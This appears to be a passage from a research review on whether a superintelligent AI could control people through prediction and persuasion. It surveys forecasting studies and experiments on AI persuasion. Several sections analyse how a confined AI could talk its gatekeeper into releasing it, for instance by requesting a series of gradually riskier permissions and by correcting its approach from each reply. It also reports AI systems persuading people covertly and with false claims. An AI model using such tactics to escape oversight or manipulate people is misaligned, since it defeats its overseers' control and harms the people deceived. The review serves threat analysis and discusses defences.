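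Chaos makes it harder to manipulate people by emulating their brains. If a machine could emulate a gatekeeper's brain exactly, it could try a million messages on the copy and send one that worked. Without an exact copy, it could only estimate odds, for example that a message works on 30% of people like this gatekeeper. Heninger and Johnson therefore think that unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over anyone. AI Impacts proposes checking this by finding out how much control the most skilled human brainwashers have achieved, but it has not done so.

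The argument that a superintelligence could steer people is only slightly weaker if the superintelligence cannot make an exact copy of a person's brain. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best people, such as Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, on several important dimensions. This definition does not require inputs that hijack the mind as a software exploit hijacks a program. Clinton and Zhou were very influential without being able to emulate a brain.

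Chaos still allows some useful planning, since people already plan usefully. The important question is how much predictable structure people have not yet found, which can only be determined by measurement.

### Lives, answers and averages

The best-known measurement is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The teams saw the outcomes for some families and had to predict them for the rest.

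The score was the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for the family's material hardship and the child's school grades. They scored only about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent losing a job and a parent taking part in job training. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine learning.

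The teams used 2017 methods, and today's models might extract somewhat more from the same data. But if the data had allowed much better predictions, 160 teams would probably have improved more on a four-variable model. The questionnaires didn't cover everything that mattered, and some of it happened after the last one. The teams were also predicting six years ahead, while a persuader usually needs to predict only how someone will answer the next message.

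People are much easier to predict over short periods and in familiar settings. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own. A model could in principle score higher than that. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A better model could therefore have matched more of the answers, but part of each person's answers was noise.

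In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. Many of these tasks were artificial, such as choosing between slot machines, and participants risked little.

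The average response of a group is easier to predict than the response of one person. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, and the match was just as good for studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model. But forecasting an average effect accurately does little to predict how any one person will respond. If a message raises the share of people who support a policy from 50% to 55%, a model can forecast that effect perfectly and still explain only about 0.25% of the variation in who supports it.

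A machine trying to shift an election can work with averages, but one that needs a particular gatekeeper to say yes needs to know about that person. Text helps less than one might expect. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the categories of words they used explained about 5% of the variation. The article is about Thorsten-4, a commercial model that predicts behaviour from interviews and emails, and which its makers claim is 90% accurate. That figure means little without a base rate, since someone who predicts every morning that a given driver will not crash that day is right more than 99.9% of the time.

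By summer 2026 the ten best bots on Metaculus were almost exactly level with its professional forecasters at predicting public events. This supports a weak version of step 2, in which machines match the best human forecasters at far less cost per question. It does not yet show that machines forecast further ahead than the best people do.

### Finding out what someone is hiding

A forecaster is limited to existing data, but a machine in conversation can try to get more, perhaps by noticing what the other person conceals. People are bad at this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) puts their accuracy at detecting lies at about 54%, where chance is 50%. Software that judges a speaker's words has also reached a limit in accuracy, which *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) examines.

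Prediction of human behaviour seems to be limited more by missing information than by weak reasoning. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could spot hidden disagreement, where two people seem to agree but privately do not. The models first saw only the public conversation, then also saw either the participants' unspoken thoughts or their private background. Either addition raised the score by more than 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and having both added little more. With the private material, three models of very different strength all scored between about 76 and 84. The weakest, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, then did better than every larger model that had seen only the conversation. A superintelligence, though, would presumably infer more from the conversation alone than today's models do.

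In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave language models a person's plan for a robot and an incomplete list of that person's goals, then had them work out the missing goals. The models seldom asked questions unless prompted to.

AI systems do much better when the task is to extract a secret. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that it has run dozens of studies of influence with more than 80,000 participants. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about this research, Gausen describes deception games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if it was an AI. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at getting the information anyway.

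This is the most direct evidence that a machine can overcome a lack of data by talking. But the participants had to work out whether they were talking to an AI, so some of its success may have come from passing as human, an advantage it would not have with a gatekeeper who already knows the box contains an AI. It is also harder to establish which models are best at this kind of task. Another of the institute's games covered 35 models in 5,060 conversations, or about 145 each if evenly divided. That is enough to distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds two-thirds of the time, but not to rank models that are close together.

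Strategic games test whether a model can act on what it infers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play two economic games against opponents of varying sophistication, and compared them with 251 people. GPT-5 adjusted how many layers of "she thinks that I think" reasoning it used to suit the opponent, and did better than the human participants. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, reports that GPT-5 also beat people at a task in which players had to get other agents to believe a particular thing through actions rather than conversation.

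People are still better at predicting behaviour in some settings. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) compared human observers with ROTE, a method that represents a player's behaviour as a short program. In a building game, ROTE was better at predicting repetitive behaviour such as patrolling, while people were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour. ROTE required a much weaker system than GPT-5, so this advantage may not last. The result suggests that a gatekeeper who follows a fixed routine is easier to predict than one who thinks about what the routine is for.

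### Long-term goals and short-term tools

Taking over the world would take a long time, and events further in the future are usually harder to predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used this to argue against expecting a takeover by superior intelligence. As AI Impacts summarises it, more skill keeps helping with short-term goals because detailed prediction is still possible, but extra intelligence soon stops helping with long-term goals because the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb.

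In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers, judges and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. One interpretation is that intelligence matters more in jobs with shorter horizons. If so, people could keep the long-term decisions for themselves and use AI for short-term tasks, such as writing a program or forecasting next month's sales. An AI that ran a company by itself would then have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

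In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, gives a further reason to expect long-term social forecasts to fail. Governments change their plans when they see what others are doing, whereas the weather does not change when people prepare for it, so Brenner expects political forecasts to remain less accurate than weather forecasts. Both sides will also have AI systems working for them. Historical data can mislead too. In 1962 American spy planes stopped flying over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never placed any abroad before.

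AI Impacts points out that how far ahead one is predicting matters less than Barak and Edelman suggest. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while a pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds. AI Impacts adds that good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, so a long-term planner still needs skill, even if extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The Swedish data also have other explanations. If voters and boards look for charisma as well as intelligence, the people they choose will be less intelligent on average than people chosen for intelligence alone. Medical schools, unlike elections, select heavily on grades. A comparison between professions also covers only a narrow range of human ability, so it provides little evidence about a mind far outside that range.

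AI Impacts also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are predictable in principle. It thinks the argument narrows the expected gap, but not to near zero, which seems right.

The reactions that make politics hard to forecast can also help anyone trying to change it. Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do, as when each general joins a coup because he believes the others already support it. A machine that could create that belief would not need to predict what the generals would have done if left alone. It would also see how each general responded before it approached the next.

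### Repeated correction

The main reply to the chaos argument is that steering depends more on feedback than on foresight. A cyclist cannot forecast the next minute's wobbles but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control even a chaotic system like the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting what they do every day as new uncertainties grow.

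Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping a group's support for a proposal at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. To make the task hard, suppose that any distance from 60 doubles each day, and that unforeseen events push support up or down by up to one more point a day. A plan made on the first day and never revised will fail, because a push of a tenth of a point on day one grows on its own to 51 points by day ten, and no amount of thought on day one could have predicted that push.

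If the machine measures support every evening to within half a point and pushes it back toward the target by the measured distance, at most half a point of error remains. That error doubles to at most one point overnight, and new events add at most one more, so the group is never more than two points from the target. The machine does this without a forecast beyond the next day. If it waits longer between corrections, the distance grows quickly.

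| Days between corrections | Greatest possible distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points |
| 2 | 5 points |
| 3 | 11 points |
| 5 | 47 points |

The machine also needs enough strength. If it can move support by only one point a day, even with perfect measurement a run of bad luck can take the distance from two points to three, then five, then nine, and the machine never catches up. But it doesn't need much information. According to a result in control theory, the minimum for a system whose errors double every day is just over one bit a day, slightly more than one honest answer to a yes-or-no question. For the pinball, the minimum is about 2.3 bits per bounce.

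Real opinions rarely run away like this. They often drift back towards where they started, so a persuader may have to keep pushing just to hold what it has gained. But steering them has similar requirements. The machine needs repeated contact with people, a reasonably accurate reading of their opinions and the power to change them. It also has to react before errors become too large to correct, and thinking fast removes only its own part of the delay.

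A conversation with a gatekeeper meets some of these conditions very well, because each reply shows within a minute or so how the gatekeeper took the last message. But the gatekeeper can hide doubts or end the conversation, and the box stays closed if they only come close to agreeing to open it. Small corrections work best when partial success is still useful. A machine might therefore ask for a series of small permissions, such as access to one web page, then a search engine, then its own account, each only slightly riskier than the one before.

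The people outside can use feedback too. If a machine moves its gatekeeper two points a day, the gatekeeper may have moved 14 points before a supervisor who reads the transcripts weekly notices, compared with two if the supervisor reads them daily. Frequent changes of gatekeeper force the machine to start again with someone it does not know, and delivering its messages in weekly batches slows every correction it makes. Chalmers's advice to keep information from leaking in protects against foresight by denying the machine data for its model, but it protects against feedback only if the machine also never learns which of its messages worked.

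## Experiments on persuasion by AI in conversation

Quick feedback helps a persuader only if they know what to write next. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations, that tested whether AI is better at this than skilled people. In the first three experiments, listeners answered three questions about how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, which together gave a score from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and answered the same questions again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told the listeners which.

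People's ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade them, so a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers counted only the difference between the groups as persuasion. If agreement rises from 50 to 65 after a persuasive chat and from 50 to 52 after a neutral one, the effect is 13 percentage points (pp). This average could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that about one person in eight went from complete disagreement to complete agreement and the rest didn't change.

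### AI against champion debaters

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament for crowd workers | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

AI beat every group. Its lead over the elite debaters had a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also had the advantage of choosing the ten statements by vote and spending about eight paid hours researching them, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation.

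Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and even the best reached only 9.9 points, about four fewer than AI. Of the people who disagreed with a statement beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Still, debaters train to impress judges, and canvassers usually talk to people rather than type. The researchers did not test leading politicians, negotiators or salespeople, so the result does not meet Linch's standard of beating the very best people. It also concerns persuasion by strangers, and people may resist a stranger's message but accept the same one from a friend or a doctor.

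Chess players improved after computers began to beat them, and debaters might too. The researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view. They could look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. They then argued about the same statements again.

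After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts. But their effect on listeners rose by only one point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have risen at all. AI remained 4.1 points ahead. Eight hours is a short time to learn a new style, and people might learn more from years of competing against such systems. But the debaters were copying the AI, and they could not have gained its main advantage through practice.

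### Throughput or better arguments

An AI that writes 294 words in under a second is far faster than any human typist. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version limited to replies about as short and as slow as a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
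| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| AI held to human throughput | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The debaters' gap is larger here than in the first table because this comparison uses only the AI conversations from their own experiment.)

The restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). So in this setting AI's lead over the best humans came from its speed, and there is no sign that it argued better word for word. The experiment would have detected a large advantage in quality, but could have missed one of a point and a half.

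A tie with champion debaters is still remarkable for a general-purpose system following a short set of instructions. The debaters had by then done about 16 hours of paid research and held about 25 practice conversations each. The restricted AI moved listeners by nearly ten points, about twice as far as ordinary crowd workers had in the earlier experiment, so its arguments were probably better than most people's, even without the extra words.

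The extra words mattered because they contained more facts. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to slow down, listeners found it more human, but its scores for strong arguments and for teaching them something fell by almost 12 points each, about twice as much as its scores for being understanding or enjoyable to talk to.

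The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasion, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the debaters. They may have chosen their facts better, or done something else well that a count of claims doesn't measure.

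There are three plausible reasons why more claims persuade more people, and the data do not distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. The second possibility matters most for a superintelligence, because a machine with an excellent model of the listener could skip the list and open with that argument.

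Giving people more text and claims will not by itself make AI much more persuasive. In a typical conversation, unrestricted AI writes about 1,900 words (6.5 replies of 294 words). Reading them at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute takes about eight minutes, more than half of a 14-minute chat. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased persuasion by about four points. If the logarithmic pattern holds, four more points would require over 110 claims and about 24 minutes of reading. Reading speed is an example of Hutter's "maximal digestible rate", which an AI cannot raise by thinking faster.

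### False claims and missing comparisons

The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

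In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when it simply had to provide facts. A more likely danger than deliberate lying is that a system that produces as many claims as it can will get more of them wrong, and that listeners will not notice. Independent fact-checking would therefore give a gatekeeper some protection beyond their own judgement, but not against a case built from true facts.

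The restriction on throughput also changed several things at once, making replies shorter and slower, with fewer facts. Nobody tested an AI that wrote long replies slowly, or short ones instantly, so the effect of the delay alone is unclear. A listener who waits a minute and a half may lose interest or have time to think of objections.

The researchers drew each waiting time at random to imitate a person's, and the model did not use it to work on a better reply. The experiment therefore removed the model's advantage in writing speed but did not test what it could do with a long time to think. It also kept the instructions that had worked best for long, fact-filled answers, which may not be the best instructions for 55-word replies.

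The rules also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaigner who could paste prepared paragraphs would recover some of the lost speed, though an AI could still adapt its paragraphs to each listener without slowing down.

### Larger models, longer searches and better-known listeners

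A few years ago, AI had no such lead. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were almost equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.09. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation.

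The results varied between studies, and 12 comparisons are too few to explain why. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for several differences at once, conversation was more persuasive than single messages, but GPT-3 models also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. They warn that this analysis may fit noise. The average is best read as describing older models, mostly writing single messages, a format that does not suit them, so newer models could still be more persuasive than humans in live conversation.

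*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides better evidence on how the format affects persuasion. Its experiments, which also included the test of made-up information, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

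The study also measured how persuasion changes with training computation, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring how it grows with general ability. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). If this trend continued through a million-fold increase, or six tenfold steps, it would add about 9.5 points and take the most persuasive standard model in the study from 11.8 to about 21. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but it would still be influence rather than control.

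This projection could be too high or too low. Training computation varied by a factor of about 64,000 across the models in the study, and the projection extends the line beyond that range. The gain was also clear only in models that the researchers had trained for conversation in a uniform way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85, which is consistent with no gain. Scale alone also does not explain why two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. On the other hand, all these models persuade in much the same way. A superintelligence might find methods that none of them use, and their scores cannot be used to predict how well those methods would work.

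The evidence on single messages gives no reason to expect faster growth in persuasiveness. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a 2024 experiment with 24 models and 25,982 American adults, in which the gains in persuasiveness shrank as models got larger.

The *Science* experiments also tested a simple form of thinking longer before replying. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open models. One of them was small enough to run on a laptop, and the method made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. For the companies' own models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models'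 drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

How much such a search helps depends on how well the machine predicts the listener, the subject of step 2 of the argument for control. The experiment suggests that today's models do not predict listeners well enough for the search to help much.

Information about the listener helped even less. The researchers gave some models the listener's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine other facts, such as age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. These were short profiles, and a machine that had read someone's messages for years might benefit much more from what it knew. But if understanding the listener were already a large part of what makes AI persuasive, even a short profile should have helped more.

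The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were false, compared with 16% overall.

### Votes, signatures and donations

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about ten points. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these effects are several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

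The smaller American figure may reflect how much voters already knew and felt about Donald Trump. AI's lead over human experts was also smaller with listeners who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew little (7.0 points). A gatekeeper who has thought hard about the dangers of AI would resemble the better-informed listeners. But the Nature experiments measured opinions and intentions, not how people voted.

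The AI Security Institute's study *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults each talked with an AI for about seven minutes about one of several petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The AI had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and pressed the button.

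In the first experiment, the AI conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, a few minutes of conversation raised it by 19.7 points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the institute's research, gives the increase as from about 21% to about 40%. About three in five people still declined to sign after talking to the AI, although signing was free and took a minute.

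The AI's effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the petition, while its effect on opinions was strongest among those who did not. The AI was mostly getting sympathisers to act, which is easier than getting people to do something they oppose. This would be useful to a machine that can approach millions of people to find the few who are willing, as in Karnofsky's scenario, but much less useful to a machine that has to persuade a single gatekeeper who wants to keep it contained.

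Changing minds and getting people to act also seem to require different methods. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments added 20.6 points, helping them plan when and how to sign added 21.2, and letting the AI combine all the methods added 23.7. A confined machine might use the small-commitments method by asking for a series of small permissions.

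Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. They conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the first experiment compared just 15 versions and the second just eight. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The reversal for fact-based instructions is better evidence, since it is based on data from thousands of people.

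In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, listeners had earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. The AI's lead was 14.7 percentage points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person.

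The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond questionnaires. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the decision involved was very small. Over the seven years, the company had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Its canvassers are used to asking for much larger sums, and the skills that persuade someone to give £36 may differ from those that persuade someone to give 20 pence out of a windfall. Linch also accepts that experiments could understate AI's persuasive ability, since practical and ethical constraints prevent researchers from drawing out everything a model could do. A persuader trying to take control would not feel bound by those ethical constraints.

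### After the conversation

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with listeners from their first three experiments. About two-thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the same statements again after a median of ten months. Among the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

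About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not donate detectably more than those who had chatted about something neutral.

AI's effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About 15% remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if the effect had kept shrinking at the same monthly rate. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and topics, so they give only a rough idea of how the effect fades. That a small effect lasted makes it unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

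How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. Someone trying to win an election in ten months would have to keep returning to the same voters, and these experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A machine trying to persuade its gatekeeper to release it needs agreement only once, since regret the next morning would come too late. The relevant effect is then the one right after the conversation, and the best defence is a delay between agreeing to a release and carrying it out.

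### Stakes and willing listeners

The experiments partly support step 1 of the argument, that the system thinks faster and better than people. In written conversation, AI outperforms people who are very good at arguing because it is faster. When limited to human length and speed, it argues as well as a well-prepared champion. This is a high level, but far below the vast superiority that defines a quality superintelligence.

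These experiments give little support to step 2. The AI systems persuaded people mainly by telling them a great deal, and information about the individual listener hardly helped. An AI can therefore be more persuasive than a person without having a better model of the listener, so its persuasiveness alone does not show that it understands them better. This also means that a machine could reach step 3 by a different path from the one Chalmers describes.

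Step 3 requires a machine to steer people's choices toward its goals, but the experiments show influence over people who had little to lose by agreeing. The listeners had signed up for paid research, at about £12 an hour, expected to spend the time in conversation, and had no reason to distrust their partner. Even so, just over half of those who opposed a statement did not support it afterwards. A guard who knows that the other side is an AI, has orders to refuse and can stop reading is much harder to persuade. Knowing that it is an AI may not help the guard, though, since labelling messages as AI-written has not so far made them less persuasive.

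Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to a conflict of interest in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers, so it cost some participants money. DeepSeek v3 beat the humans only when pushing the right answer.

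However, a quiz taker who accepts a wrong answer thinks it is right, and so does not knowingly give anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion against self-interest is therefore still largely untested. A gatekeeper might release a machine because they mistakenly believe it is safe, or might know the danger and give in anyway, and these two kinds of failure need separate tests.

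A test of the second kind would have to make refusal valuable. Researchers could give each participant £500, to keep unless they press a button during a two-hour conversation. Participants would know that their partner is an AI, that its goal is to get them to press the button, and that it may lie. Because the money is a gift, those who press the button would end up no poorer than they began, which makes the test easier to defend to an ethics committee than one that risks their savings. Some participants would instead face skilled human persuaders under the same rules. Others would have the button but no persuader, because a few people will press it out of curiosity.

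The most important result is the share of people who press the button. An average shift in attitude could hide a few people who give in completely, and a few are enough to defeat a badly designed safeguard. Ruling out even a low rate is expensive. If none of 300 participants gives in, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if any one of 200 employees could release a machine, at least one of them probably would. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 participants without a single failure, and would have to pay them £1.5 million in total.

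Varying the amount would be more informative than any single result. If nearly as many people give up £500 as give up £5, self-interest is a weak defence and the case for step 3 becomes much stronger. If far fewer people give up the larger amounts, there is good reason to expect a gatekeeper with much more at stake to resist an AI of the same ability.

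## Influence outside the experiment

Everyone in these experiments had agreed beforehand to have a conversation, usually for pay. A political campaign or a hostile AI has to find people willing to listen. Tadepalli thinks this is the main reason AI's lead over human experts has not been seen outside the laboratory.

### Finding someone who will listen

His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and only 10–20% of those kept chatting for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. If everyone who replied had moved 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, about as far as AI moved listeners in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the average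 targeted voter would still have moved only about 0.2 points. But without a reply rate for texts from human volunteers, the 1.7% figure doesn't show whether voters ignore chatbots more than they ignore people.

The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. They also did worse than the polls predicted, when effective advertising should have helped them do better. But polls miss for many reasons, and the failure of AI-generated advertisements is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of its five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and some operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because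 nobody else did. But those operations used older models, and the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, when successful ones would be harder to find.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, expects similar friction. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) writes that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign using AI would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of about a quarter to a half. The saving is limited because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

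People may be more willing to argue about politics with an AI than with another person, even if they would rather do neither. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how much Americans dislike discussing immigration with a political opponent. In an experiment, 608 participants repeatedly chose between three minutes of such a conversation and some period of thinking about their own death. The typical participant found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, but only 5.06 minutes if it was an AI.

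### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to influence. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began conspicuously bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

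Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group kept the ordinary assistant, while another got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The third group also kept the ordinary assistant, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end of the eight weeks.

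| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in attitude on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Words in sentences that named UBI, median per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The interval around the 1 pp figure includes zero, so the hidden argument may not have increased support for the payment. The estimates in the first two rows use three questions and are more precise, but even their effects are barely distinguishable from zero. The open conversation worked about as well as the laboratory studies would suggest. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

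The hidden argument had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to make it. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the home page to make the topic more likely. UBI was also a favourable choice of topic, since people talk to chatbots about money and work much more often than about abortion or immigration. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

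The rarity of persuasive exchanges cannot fully explain the small effect. Counting only people who encountered the argument roughly doubles the estimate, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as users with the fewest openings, yet their views shifted no further. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

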